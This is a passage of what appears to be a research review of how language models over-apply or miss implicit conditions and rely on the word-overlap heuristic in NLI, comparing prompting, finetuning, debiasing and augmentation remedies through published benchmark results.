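| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.653 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 9.9 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | – |

All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed present ones, so Active accuracy overstated how well each model tracked the conditions. Ranking the models by selectivity also changed their order. Claude Opus 4.6 was perfect on the Active items but only fourth in selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 moved up from fifth to second.

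Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but the human score is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios. The 95% confidence intervals for the top four models include the human score, so only the other six are clearly below it.

Models over-applied conditions at similar rates in every type of scenario, but the conditions they missed were mostly ones that require an object to be present. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in only 47% of those cases, but in every Active case of the other types. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the object-presence cases right.

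Stating the condition helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised accuracy on Active items more than adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover did, by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. Users can therefore get a better answer by mentioning the condition, but someone who asks about the car wash usually hasn't thought to mention it.

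### Prompts that ask for the conditions

A user can give a general instruction without knowing the condition. Li and colleagues tested three such instructions on CORE-100. One asked the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and one to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. A fourth asked the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place were unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. They analyzed the fourth separately because it reveals the kind of contrast the test measures.

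The table shows the change in selectivity compared with the same model without the added instruction.

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

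The researchers planned twelve comparisons in advance for the first three prompts. Only one improvement remained significant after correction for multiple tests, a 0.041 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity from breaking down the goal. Six of the twelve changes were negative.

Some of the models had little room to improve on the Active items, but GPT-5.4 missed the condition in about 8% of them, and nearly all of those misses involved an object that had to be present. Each of the three prompts raised its Active accuracy by only 0.4 points. Even when told to list what the goal required, it apparently overlooked the car, or listed it and didn't use it. The same instruction made it choose the cautious action 4.9 points more often when the condition was absent.

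The fourth prompt hurt performance the most. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active cases hardly changed, but it chose the cautious action in about 43% of Removed cases, up from 12%, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. The model's label bias changed, and it also became worse at telling the two versions apart, since its *d′*, calculated from the overall rates, fell from about 3.0 to 1.9.

These results are stronger evidence against large benefits from the tested prompts than against small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.027 from listing conditions, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.10. The tests also used only one wording of each instruction, and other wordings might work better.

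### How the same prompt looked like a fix

The instruction to list conditions seemed to work on HOB. When a prompt counted as solved only if all ten samples were correct, the instruction raised GPT-5.4's score over all 500 prompts from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%, but hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The Llama result looks different when broken down by version.

| Model | Condition present, before | Condition present, after | Condition removed, before | Condition removed, after |
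|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 82.4% | 58.9% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 57.0% | 28.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5% | 84.5% | 60.3% | 61.7% |

Llama 4 Scout got worse at noticing conditions, even though the instruction was meant to improve this. Its overall score rose because it applied fewer conditions that were absent.

GPT-5.4 improved on both versions, so the mix of items can't explain why its gain disappeared on CORE-100. The strict rule may be part of the reason, since it gives a model credit for a whole new item when its correct samples go from nine to ten. HOB also uses free-text answers and a judge model, while CORE-100 uses a forced choice. Li and colleagues do not attribute the disagreement to any single difference.

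Judge models can introduce errors in paired tests. GPT-5.4 graded 480 CORE-100 answers whose choices a program had already extracted. With neutral grading instructions, it agreed with the program every time. When the instructions described the original condition for both versions, it marked 95 of 96 correct Removed answers as wrong. HOB's judge received a note when a condition was absent, but two people who regraded a sample of its verdicts agreed with it less often on those items.

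In a related paper, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) offer an explanation for why instructions to check conditions lead models to over-apply them. They tested four such prompts on ten models. With every prompt, the models mentioned the hidden condition in 84% to 96% of their replies. Mentioning the condition was associated with correct answers when it applied, but the models also mentioned it, and acted on it, when it didn't apply.

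The mechanism is plausible, but the effects they report are far larger than those on CORE-100. The difference between accuracy with and without the condition grew by 28 to 65 points. Without the condition, DeepSeek R1 with some thinking allowed was right in at most 22% of cases, compared with 88% on CORE-100. Their scenarios came from HOB and lacked CORE-100's validated pairs, so the choice of items or the scoring probably inflated the effect.

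Li, Krishnan and Padman also examined the internal activations of two open models. A simple classifier could predict from these activations whether the condition applied, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied activations from a prompt that stated the condition into one that left it implicit. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly toward the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. A model can thus represent the relevant information in a form that doesn't affect its answer, which would limit what asking it to "check" can achieve.

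### Studies in which structured prompts helped

Results on the car-wash question itself are much more favorable to prompting. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version with the car wash 100 meters away, running each of six system prompts 20 times. One prompt used STAR, a job-interview framework that has the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order.

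| System prompt | Answers recommending driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

Jo credits the "task" step. In all 17 correct STAR replies, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash or something similar. In the three wrong ones, it described the task in terms of the person. Writing down the goal seems to have brought the condition into the text before the model chose an answer.

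That is better evidence of a real effect than the accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that the effect is selective. The correct answer was always "drive," so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would also score 100%. Asking about a gift card under the same prompts would show whether the effect is selective. The study also doesn't directly contradict the CORE-100 results, which cover neither STAR nor prompted versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

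*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up by the same researcher, shows that the gain can be lost when the framework is part of a longer prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 of 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. With the same framework inside an interview-coaching app's prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

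The longer prompt told the model to lead with specifics. In one reply from a separate manual test, the model first recommended walking, then worked through STAR and concluded that the car had to be there. Jo argues that committing to an answer before reasoning defeats the framework. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two prompts differ in many other ways, and no trial changed only the order. The follow-up also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the new model may have needed less help than the old one.

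*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a larger study than Jo's first, collected 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected the premise in 54.8% of cases. Instructions to check feasibility substantially improved the results of both models that received them. An open request to check first worked better than a required verdict, perhaps because models sometimes wrote the verdict and then ignored it. But the study has the same gap as Jo's first one, because every request was impossible and a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

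### Instructions to use a legitimate shortcut

Instructions can strongly change how a model works on a problem. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies arithmetic shortcuts, which, unlike the overlap heuristic, are valid when they apply. For example, 98 × 34 can be calculated as 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34. Each problem has a matched control without an easy shortcut.

With an ordinary request to reason step by step, five models used shortcuts in 20% to 39% of their answers to four-digit problems where a shortcut was possible. When they were prompted to use easy calculations, intuition and estimation, the rate rose to between 68% and 86%.

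GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by up to 15 points on problems with shortcuts, while the two models with 8 billion parameters gained nothing or got worse. GPT-4.1-mini also gained an average of 9 points on the controls, so the benefit didn't come only from shortcuts. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, and shorter reasoning may have helped the model finish in time.

Models were much worse at judging when a shortcut applies. Zhuang and colleagues asked them whether each problem could be solved significantly faster with mental math or a clever observation. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to every problem, whether or not it had a shortcut. Selectivity, the rate of "yes" answers on shortcut problems minus the rate on controls, was between −0.02 and 0.05 for the five models.

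Some of those answers are defensible. For example, one published control is 47 times 40, which many people would do in their heads. Even so, a difference near zero means that the models had little ability to tell where a method applied, although the instruction got them to use it more often.

### Adding a meaning representation to an NLI prompt

For lexical overlap, a prompt can supply an analysis of who did what, rather than only asking the model to check. Min, Yang and Wein did this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. The graph for "The judge advised the scientist" marks the judge as the adviser and the scientist as the person advised. They used a program to produce the graphs and gave them to GPT-4o with or without the original sentences.

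| Input | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 91% | 82% |
| Sentences and AMR | 75% | 87% |
| AMR only | 68% | 70% |

Adding the graphs improved performance on HANS but greatly reduced it on MNLI. Including five worked examples in the prompt barely changed this pattern. With the graphs, GPT-4o answered "No" 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more times on MNLI.

These counts let us estimate how answers changed for entailments and non-entailments. HANS has 30,000 pairs, so a five-point gain is about 1,500 more correct answers. That implies that roughly 1,600 more non-entailments received a correct "No" and at most a few hundred more entailments received a wrong one. On MNLI, which has nearly 10,000 pairs, about 1,900 more entailments received a wrong "No," while only about 350 more non-entailments received a correct one.

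Min, Yang and Wein conclude that the graphs exaggerate surface differences. In one MNLI pair, the premise is that everything you're looking for is available in a shopping mall, and the hypothesis is that everything can be found there. The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, but their graphs have a similarity score of only 27.7 out of 100. GPT-4o seems to have treated such differences as evidence against entailment. This helps on HANS, where small differences often matter, but hurts on ordinary pairs that express the same idea in different words.

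A model can also apply the original shortcut to the graphs. When the researchers trained BERT on MNLI using only the graphs, it answered "entailment" on 98.3% of HANS pairs, compared with 94.7% for the version trained on sentences. Graphs for two sentences with the same people and the same verb share most of their parts, even when the roles are reversed.

### How far the results apply to lexical overlap

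The car-wash question doesn't state the condition that decides its answer, so a model has to supply it from general knowledge. The sentence "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains everything needed to decide the answer. An instruction to list the conditions for a goal has no direct equivalent for that sentence, and a model that overlooks the need for the car may still read subjects and objects correctly. The selectivity scores on CORE-100 are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would fail on HANS.

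The risk of overcorrection carries over better. An instruction to be careful can make a model apply conditions that are absent and, on NLI, reject hypotheses that do follow. The MNLI results with AMR are an example. A test of any such instruction needs pairs on which the overlap heuristic fails and ordinary entailments, including some in which the hypothesis is worded differently from the premise.

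The most direct evidence on instructions and overlap is older and somewhat more positive. In experiments by Si and colleagues, an instruction to judge entailment made both GPT-3 models follow entailment rather than overlap more often. Those models had more room to improve than DeepSeek R1 or Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current models.

Researchers could also adapt the distance sweeps to word overlap, varying the share of words that two sentences have in common while keeping the correct label fixed. They couldn't use HANS for this, because all its pairs have complete overlap. If a model's score for "entailment" rose with the overlap, then overlap would still be affecting its judgment, even if every answer was correct.

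## Whether finetuning can remove the shortcut when prompt wording does not

Models about twenty times the size of RoBERTa-large still learn the overlap heuristic from finetuning, even when the training prompts warn against it. Jian Gao and colleagues, in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, finetuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI pairs, using only the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment." LLaMA then scored 92.0% on MNLI and 99.9% on the HANS entailment examples, but 39.2% on the HANS non-entailment examples. Qwen scored 92.8%, 99.2% and 45.1% on the same three sets.

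The researchers repeated the training with an instruction in front of every pair. The instruction was to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to predict entailment merely because the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. The researchers left the instruction out at test time to measure what the models had learned from it. Accuracy on the non-entailments rose to 42.3% for LLaMA and fell to 43.4% for Qwen.

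The training data probably explain why the warning had so little effect. On average, a random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs contains fewer than one that contradicts the heuristic, so a model can fit the data almost perfectly without following the instruction.

### Training with a helpful and a misleading instruction

Jian Gao and colleagues propose a method called Contrastive Prior Steering (CPS), which adds a second instruction that recommends the shortcut. For NLI, it tells the model to answer "entailment" if most of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The model trains on three versions of each example: one with no added instruction, one with the helpful instruction and one with the misleading instruction. The loss on each version is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, written *L*<sub>0</sub>, *L*<sub>+</sub> and *L*<sub>−</sub>. Training minimizes

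$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

Because of the minus sign, training makes the correct answer less likely when the misleading instruction is present. The researchers set γ to 0.1 and tried values of λ between 0.3 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the weights on the three losses are 1, 0.5 and −0.05. The last weight has to be small because *L*<sub>−</sub> has no upper limit, so a model could keep lowering the total loss just by getting worse at the misleading version. A cap on the size of each gradient also limits this effect.

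The method works best on AmbiMath, an artificial task with 200 training examples of the form f(*y* − 2, *y* + 2) = *y*, such as f(13, 17) = 15. Two rules, *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2, fit every example, but for f(17, 5) the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. The helpful instruction specifies which input to use but not the arithmetic, which the model must learn from the examples.

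After ordinary finetuning, LLaMA followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test cases and the second on 34.7%. Adding "use the first input" to the training prompts did not help. For f(13, 17), the answer 15 is correct whichever input the model uses, so training does not penalize the model for ignoring the instruction. CPS also lowers the probability of 15 when the same example comes with the instruction to use the second input. That seems to discourage the model from reaching the answer through the second input, although the researchers say they cannot fully explain why the effect lasts once the instructions are removed.

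They also tested the method on medical diagnosis. The model chose among five diagnoses for a written case, and half the training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. In one of the two tests, every case included a wrong suggestion. The table gives LLaMA's accuracy, measured with no added instructions at test time. The AmbiMath column averages over four instructions, which identify the relevant input by its position or by the language of its number words.

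| Training method | AmbiMath | Diagnosis, no suggestion | Diagnosis, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 50.0% | 65.8% | 37.0% |
| Helpful instruction | 49.7% | 64.0% | 43.7% |
| One instruction stating both rules | 77.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| Three versions, all with a plus sign | 75.7% | 68.1% | 40.9% |
| CPS | 97.6% | 68.2% | 45.2% |

One alternative used a single instruction telling the model to follow the good rule and avoid the bad one. This helped on AmbiMath but hurt on diagnosis, where accuracy with a wrong suggestion fell to about chance. The model's knowing both rules therefore doesn't fully explain why CPS works. The minus sign also matters, since training on the same three versions with a plus sign did much worse on AmbiMath.

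The simple helpful instruction did nearly as well as CPS on cases with a wrong suggestion. About 30 training cases had a wrong suggestion, so following the instruction helped on some of the training data. AmbiMath had no such cases, and the MNLI sample had almost none.

The instruction might also help more if it stayed in the prompt. On AmbiMath, restoring it at test time raised the average accuracy of the model trained with it from 49.7% to 72.7%. The HANS results show only that the warning had little effect once it was removed.

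On HANS, CPS raised accuracy on the non-entailments from 39.2% to 47.5% for LLaMA and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen, and neither model's MNLI accuracy fell by more than half a point. Both models still misclassified about half of the non-entailments. AmbiMath may be easier because its two rules are simple and the instruction names the right one exactly. With the harder rules 2*a* + 5 and 3*b* − 2, accuracy with CPS was only 61.6%.

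### Asking for the shortcut during training

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that uses the misleading instruction in the opposite way. The method adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, trains the model normally so that the correct label becomes more likely under the request, and removes the request at test time. The model is meant to learn to use the shortcut only when someone asks for it.

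One experiment trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and all others had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. The model lost accuracy when trained normally, but most of the loss was recovered when instructions during training told it to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, helped much less.

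Inoculation and CPS give the misleading version of the prompt opposite signs, yet both can reduce reliance on a cue. Inoculation never trains the model on the ordinary prompt, while CPS always does. Nobody seems to have compared them on the same task.

Inoculation may not work well for the overlap heuristic. In the restaurant experiment, instructions that made the model use the cue more before finetuning tended to protect it better, with a correlation of 0.90. But when Si and colleagues told text-davinci-002 to judge word overlap, it used overlap slightly less than before. If newer models respond the same way, an instruction to use overlap may be too weak to protect them. Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on agreeing with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning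 with "Respond."

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The older remedy is to add examples on which the shortcut fails to the finetuning data. Min, McCoy and colleagues generated such examples from single MNLI sentences. For instance, a program took "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" as the premise, swapped its subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection," and labeled the pair neutral. Some labels were wrong, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably also met the buyer, but accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

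The table shows BERT's results on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The last row uses a mixture of swapped sentences and passives, some of which are entailed by their premises.

| Pairs added to MNLI | Entailments | Non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 28% |
| 101 swaps | 93% | 46% |
| 405 swaps | 77% | 71% |
| 1,215 swaps | 77% | 73% |
| 405 swaps and passives | 92% | 64% |

The swaps taught BERT to reject overlapping pairs, including many that it should have accepted. Training on the mixture gave a higher average accuracy across the two halves, 78% compared with 75% for the largest set of swaps. All the swaps had the label "neutral," so they may have partly taught BERT that overlapping pairs of this kind are never entailments. The mixture included overlapping pairs with both labels.

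The improvement also carried over poorly to the other heuristics. With 1,215 swaps, accuracy rose only from 5% to 23% on the subsequence non-entailments and from 13% to 18% on the constituent ones. On pairs like the one about the managers near the scientist, accuracy rose from 12% to 23%.

Language models can now write counterexamples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) has a model make small edits to a premise so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a different label. Cues in the hypothesis alone become less useful because the same hypothesis appears with different labels. But this method doesn't guarantee the counterexamples needed here, which are pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning.

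In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote MNLI pairs under twelve instructions, one of which was to increase word overlap while preserving the label. The instruction did increase overlap, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailments with complete overlap, as in HANS. Asking for varied examples is therefore a poor substitute for generating the missing construction directly.

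### Whether model-written training data make the shortcut worse

If a language model favors overlap, training another model on its examples might reinforce that shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They finetuned one copy on MNLI to write new sentence pairs for a given label, and used about 1.8 million of its pairs as a pool. They then took classifiers trained on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI pairs and finetuned them further on up to 73,080 synthetic pairs.

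Accuracy was expected to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS, but this clearly happened only for the classifier that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. The classifier trained on all of MNLI also got worse on HANS, but its accuracy did not fall steadily as the amount of synthetic data grew. In most settings, adding real MNLI data raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding the same amount of synthetic data.

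The content of the synthetic pairs may explain the mixed results. Complete overlap was 2.4 times as common among synthetic entailments as among real ones, but also about twice as common among synthetic non-entailments, so 92% of the synthetic pairs with complete overlap were entailments, compared with 90% of the real ones. A balanced set of 73,080 pairs would contain about 89 non-entailments with complete overlap if synthetic and 45 if real. But some of the synthetic ones may be mislabeled, because Zhang and Pavlick did not filter the pairs for quality.

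They also built a deliberately biased training set in which all the entailments, and only the entailments, had complete overlap. Training on it pushed accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments toward zero. Synthetic data can therefore make a model rely much more on the heuristic, but this generator's unfiltered output was not biased enough to do so consistently.

### Finding shortcuts automatically and down-weighting them

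Developers can also keep the training data and change how much the model learns from each example. *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava's software for finding shortcuts and testing whether a classifier uses them, ends with this step. Each shortcut is a short piece of code that checks whether a sentence pair has a certain property, such as sharing more than two words, so it can label the whole training set automatically.

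Their most successful methods on HANS build on a product of experts. A small "bias model" sees only the true-or-false values and predicts the label from them. During training, its probabilities are multiplied by the main model's and rescaled:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\;p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose there are two labels, the main model gives each a 50% chance, and the bias model gives an overlapping pair a 90% chance of being an entailment. The product is then also 90%. If the pair is an entailment, the loss is only 0.11, so the main model learns little from it. If the pair is a non-entailment, the loss is 2.30, and the main model must give "non-entailment" a 90% chance to bring the product to 50%. At test time, the main model is used alone.

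The best version also gives more weight to rare combinations of shortcut and label. It raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa-base's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 18.5 points. With the simpler version, the three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75%.

Much of this improvement may come from down-weighting examples that are easy for any reason, rather than from finding the overlap shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the simpler version using only single words that correlate with a label, which cannot express overlap between two sentences. Accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments still reached 40%, compared with an average of 54% with the shortcuts found by *UNMASK*. They ran the single-word version with only one random seed, so the size of the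 difference is uncertain.

They also measure reliance directly, as the change in a model's predictions after they edit a shortcut out of a pair, and the resulting ranking differs from the one on HANS. Finetuning on data with balanced groups reduced this change by 62%, and the simpler product of experts by 52%. But on the lexical overlap non-entailments, balanced finetuning scored only 27%, half the score of the product of experts. A model can become less sensitive to overlap in ordinary MNLI pairs and still fail when overlap is complete.

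### How much of the improvement is a change in label bias

All these methods make models reject more of the false hypotheses in HANS, but a model can do this just by answering "entailment" less often overall. The table gives accuracy on each half of HANS, along with the sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) calculated from those accuracies. For BERT and RoBERTa-base with *UNMASK*, the entailment figures are calculated from the overall and non-entailment scores.

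| Model and training | Entailments | Non-entailments | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, ordinary | 99.9% | 39.2% | 2.82 | −1.68 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, CPS | 98.7% | 47.5% | 2.16 | −1.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 99.2% | 45.1% | 2.29 | −1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CPS | 99.0% | 50.3% | 2.33 | −1.16 |
| BERT, ordinary (Min, McCoy and colleagues) | 98.0% | 15.3% | 1.03 | −1.54 |
| BERT, 1,215 swaps | 86.3% | 38.0% | 0.79 | −0.70 |
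| BERT, 405 swaps and passives | 95.3% | 34.3% | 1.27 | −1.04 |
| BERT, ordinary (Ravuru and Srivastava) | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.90 | −2.06 |
| BERT, *UNMASK* with best weighting | 93.5% | 36.5% | 1.17 | −0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 98.5% | 50.5% | 2.18 | −1.08 |
| RoBERTa-base, *UNMASK* with best weighting | 95.4% | 61.7% | 1.98 | −0.69 |

The criterion moved toward zero in every case, while sensitivity rose in some and fell in others. If Qwen's threshold had changed but its sensitivity had not, it would have accepted about 98.9% of the entailments while rejecting 50.3% of the non-entailments. With CPS it accepted 99.0%, so a change in threshold could explain the whole gain.

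BERT's 93.5% with *UNMASK* also contradicts Ravuru and Srivastava's statement that every method except LEACE kept accuracy on the entailments above 97%.

The *d′* values are rough. LLaMA's apparent drop depends heavily on whether it accepted 99.9% or 99.7% of the entailments. Averaging over all of HANS can also hide real learning. After training on 1,215 swaps, BERT rejected 100% of the HANS pairs with a swapped subject and object, up from 19%, but its overall *d′* fell because it also rejected many true hypotheses of other kinds.

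Changing only the threshold is still useful when a model accepts nearly everything. But raising the threshold after ordinary finetuning takes much less compute than retraining the model, and none of the three studies compares the two. That comparison would show how much of each gain requires a new training method.

### Training on many prompts

A finetuned model can also depend too much on the wording of its training prompt. In one example from *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025), changing a single word of the prompt moved a model's accuracy from 66.9% to 86.3%. The paper's method, prompt-agnostic finetuning, replaces the fixed prompt with a large collection written by ten language models and switches to a new random prompt every few training steps.

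Wei and colleagues finetuned LLaMA 3 8B with 400 prompts and tested it on 50 new ones, using four sets of commonsense and reading questions. Average accuracy was 87.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across prompts. The next best method, which finetuned the model with a single prompt chosen by automatic search, reached 83.3% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. On Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the standard deviation fell from 8.0 points with a handwritten prompt to 0.8. About ten good prompts usually gave most of the benefit.

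This stability does not necessarily make a model less reliant on overlap. Each of the 400 prompts would be used with the same MNLI pairs, so a model that answered "entailment" to every overlapping pair would do well with all of them. Its HANS results would be the same for every wording, with a heuristic gap of 100 points.

Varying the prompts could even help a model learn the shortcut, because overlap would be one of the few features that predicted the label under every wording. This is untested, since Wei and colleagues did not try their method on HANS or PAWS. Training on many prompts could still help when combined with counterexamples, by keeping a model from using word order under one prompt and ignoring it under another.

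### What each method must know about the shortcut

Adding counterexamples requires the most specific knowledge, because a developer has to know a sentence construction on which the shortcut fails and be able to generate correctly labeled examples of it. BERT's weak results on subsequences after training on swaps suggest that each family of constructions may need its own examples.

CPS needs only a description of the shortcut, but the description in the HANS experiment was unusually good because it listed all three heuristics that HANS tests, including the subsequence and constituent ones. A developer who had noticed only that a model seemed to handle word order poorly would have to write a vaguer description. Wording mattered in another experiment by Jian Gao and colleagues, on detecting toxic comments. Five pairs of instructions gave F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.86, compared with 0.76 for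 ordinary finetuning. The two worst pairs focused on one narrow kind of toxicity.

*UNMASK* needs the least advance knowledge of the shortcuts, since a language model proposes them. Its rediscovery of the overlap bias was not entirely independent, though, because the prompt for candidate patterns includes word overlap between the sentences as an example of something the code could check. The method also cannot find shortcuts that can't be written as a simple test on the text, such as a bias toward a topic or style.

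Knowing the shortcut can also help without retraining. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to edit each test input so that the shortcut's value changes, then takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions. For the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors," an edit might be "The attorney paid the physicians a visit," which means the same but shares fewer words with the premise. The best version performed almost as well as models finetuned on data in which the shortcut did not favor any label. The right weights depend on how strongly the shortcut predicted the label in training, which the method has to estimate from the classifier's probabilities under assumptions that may not hold.
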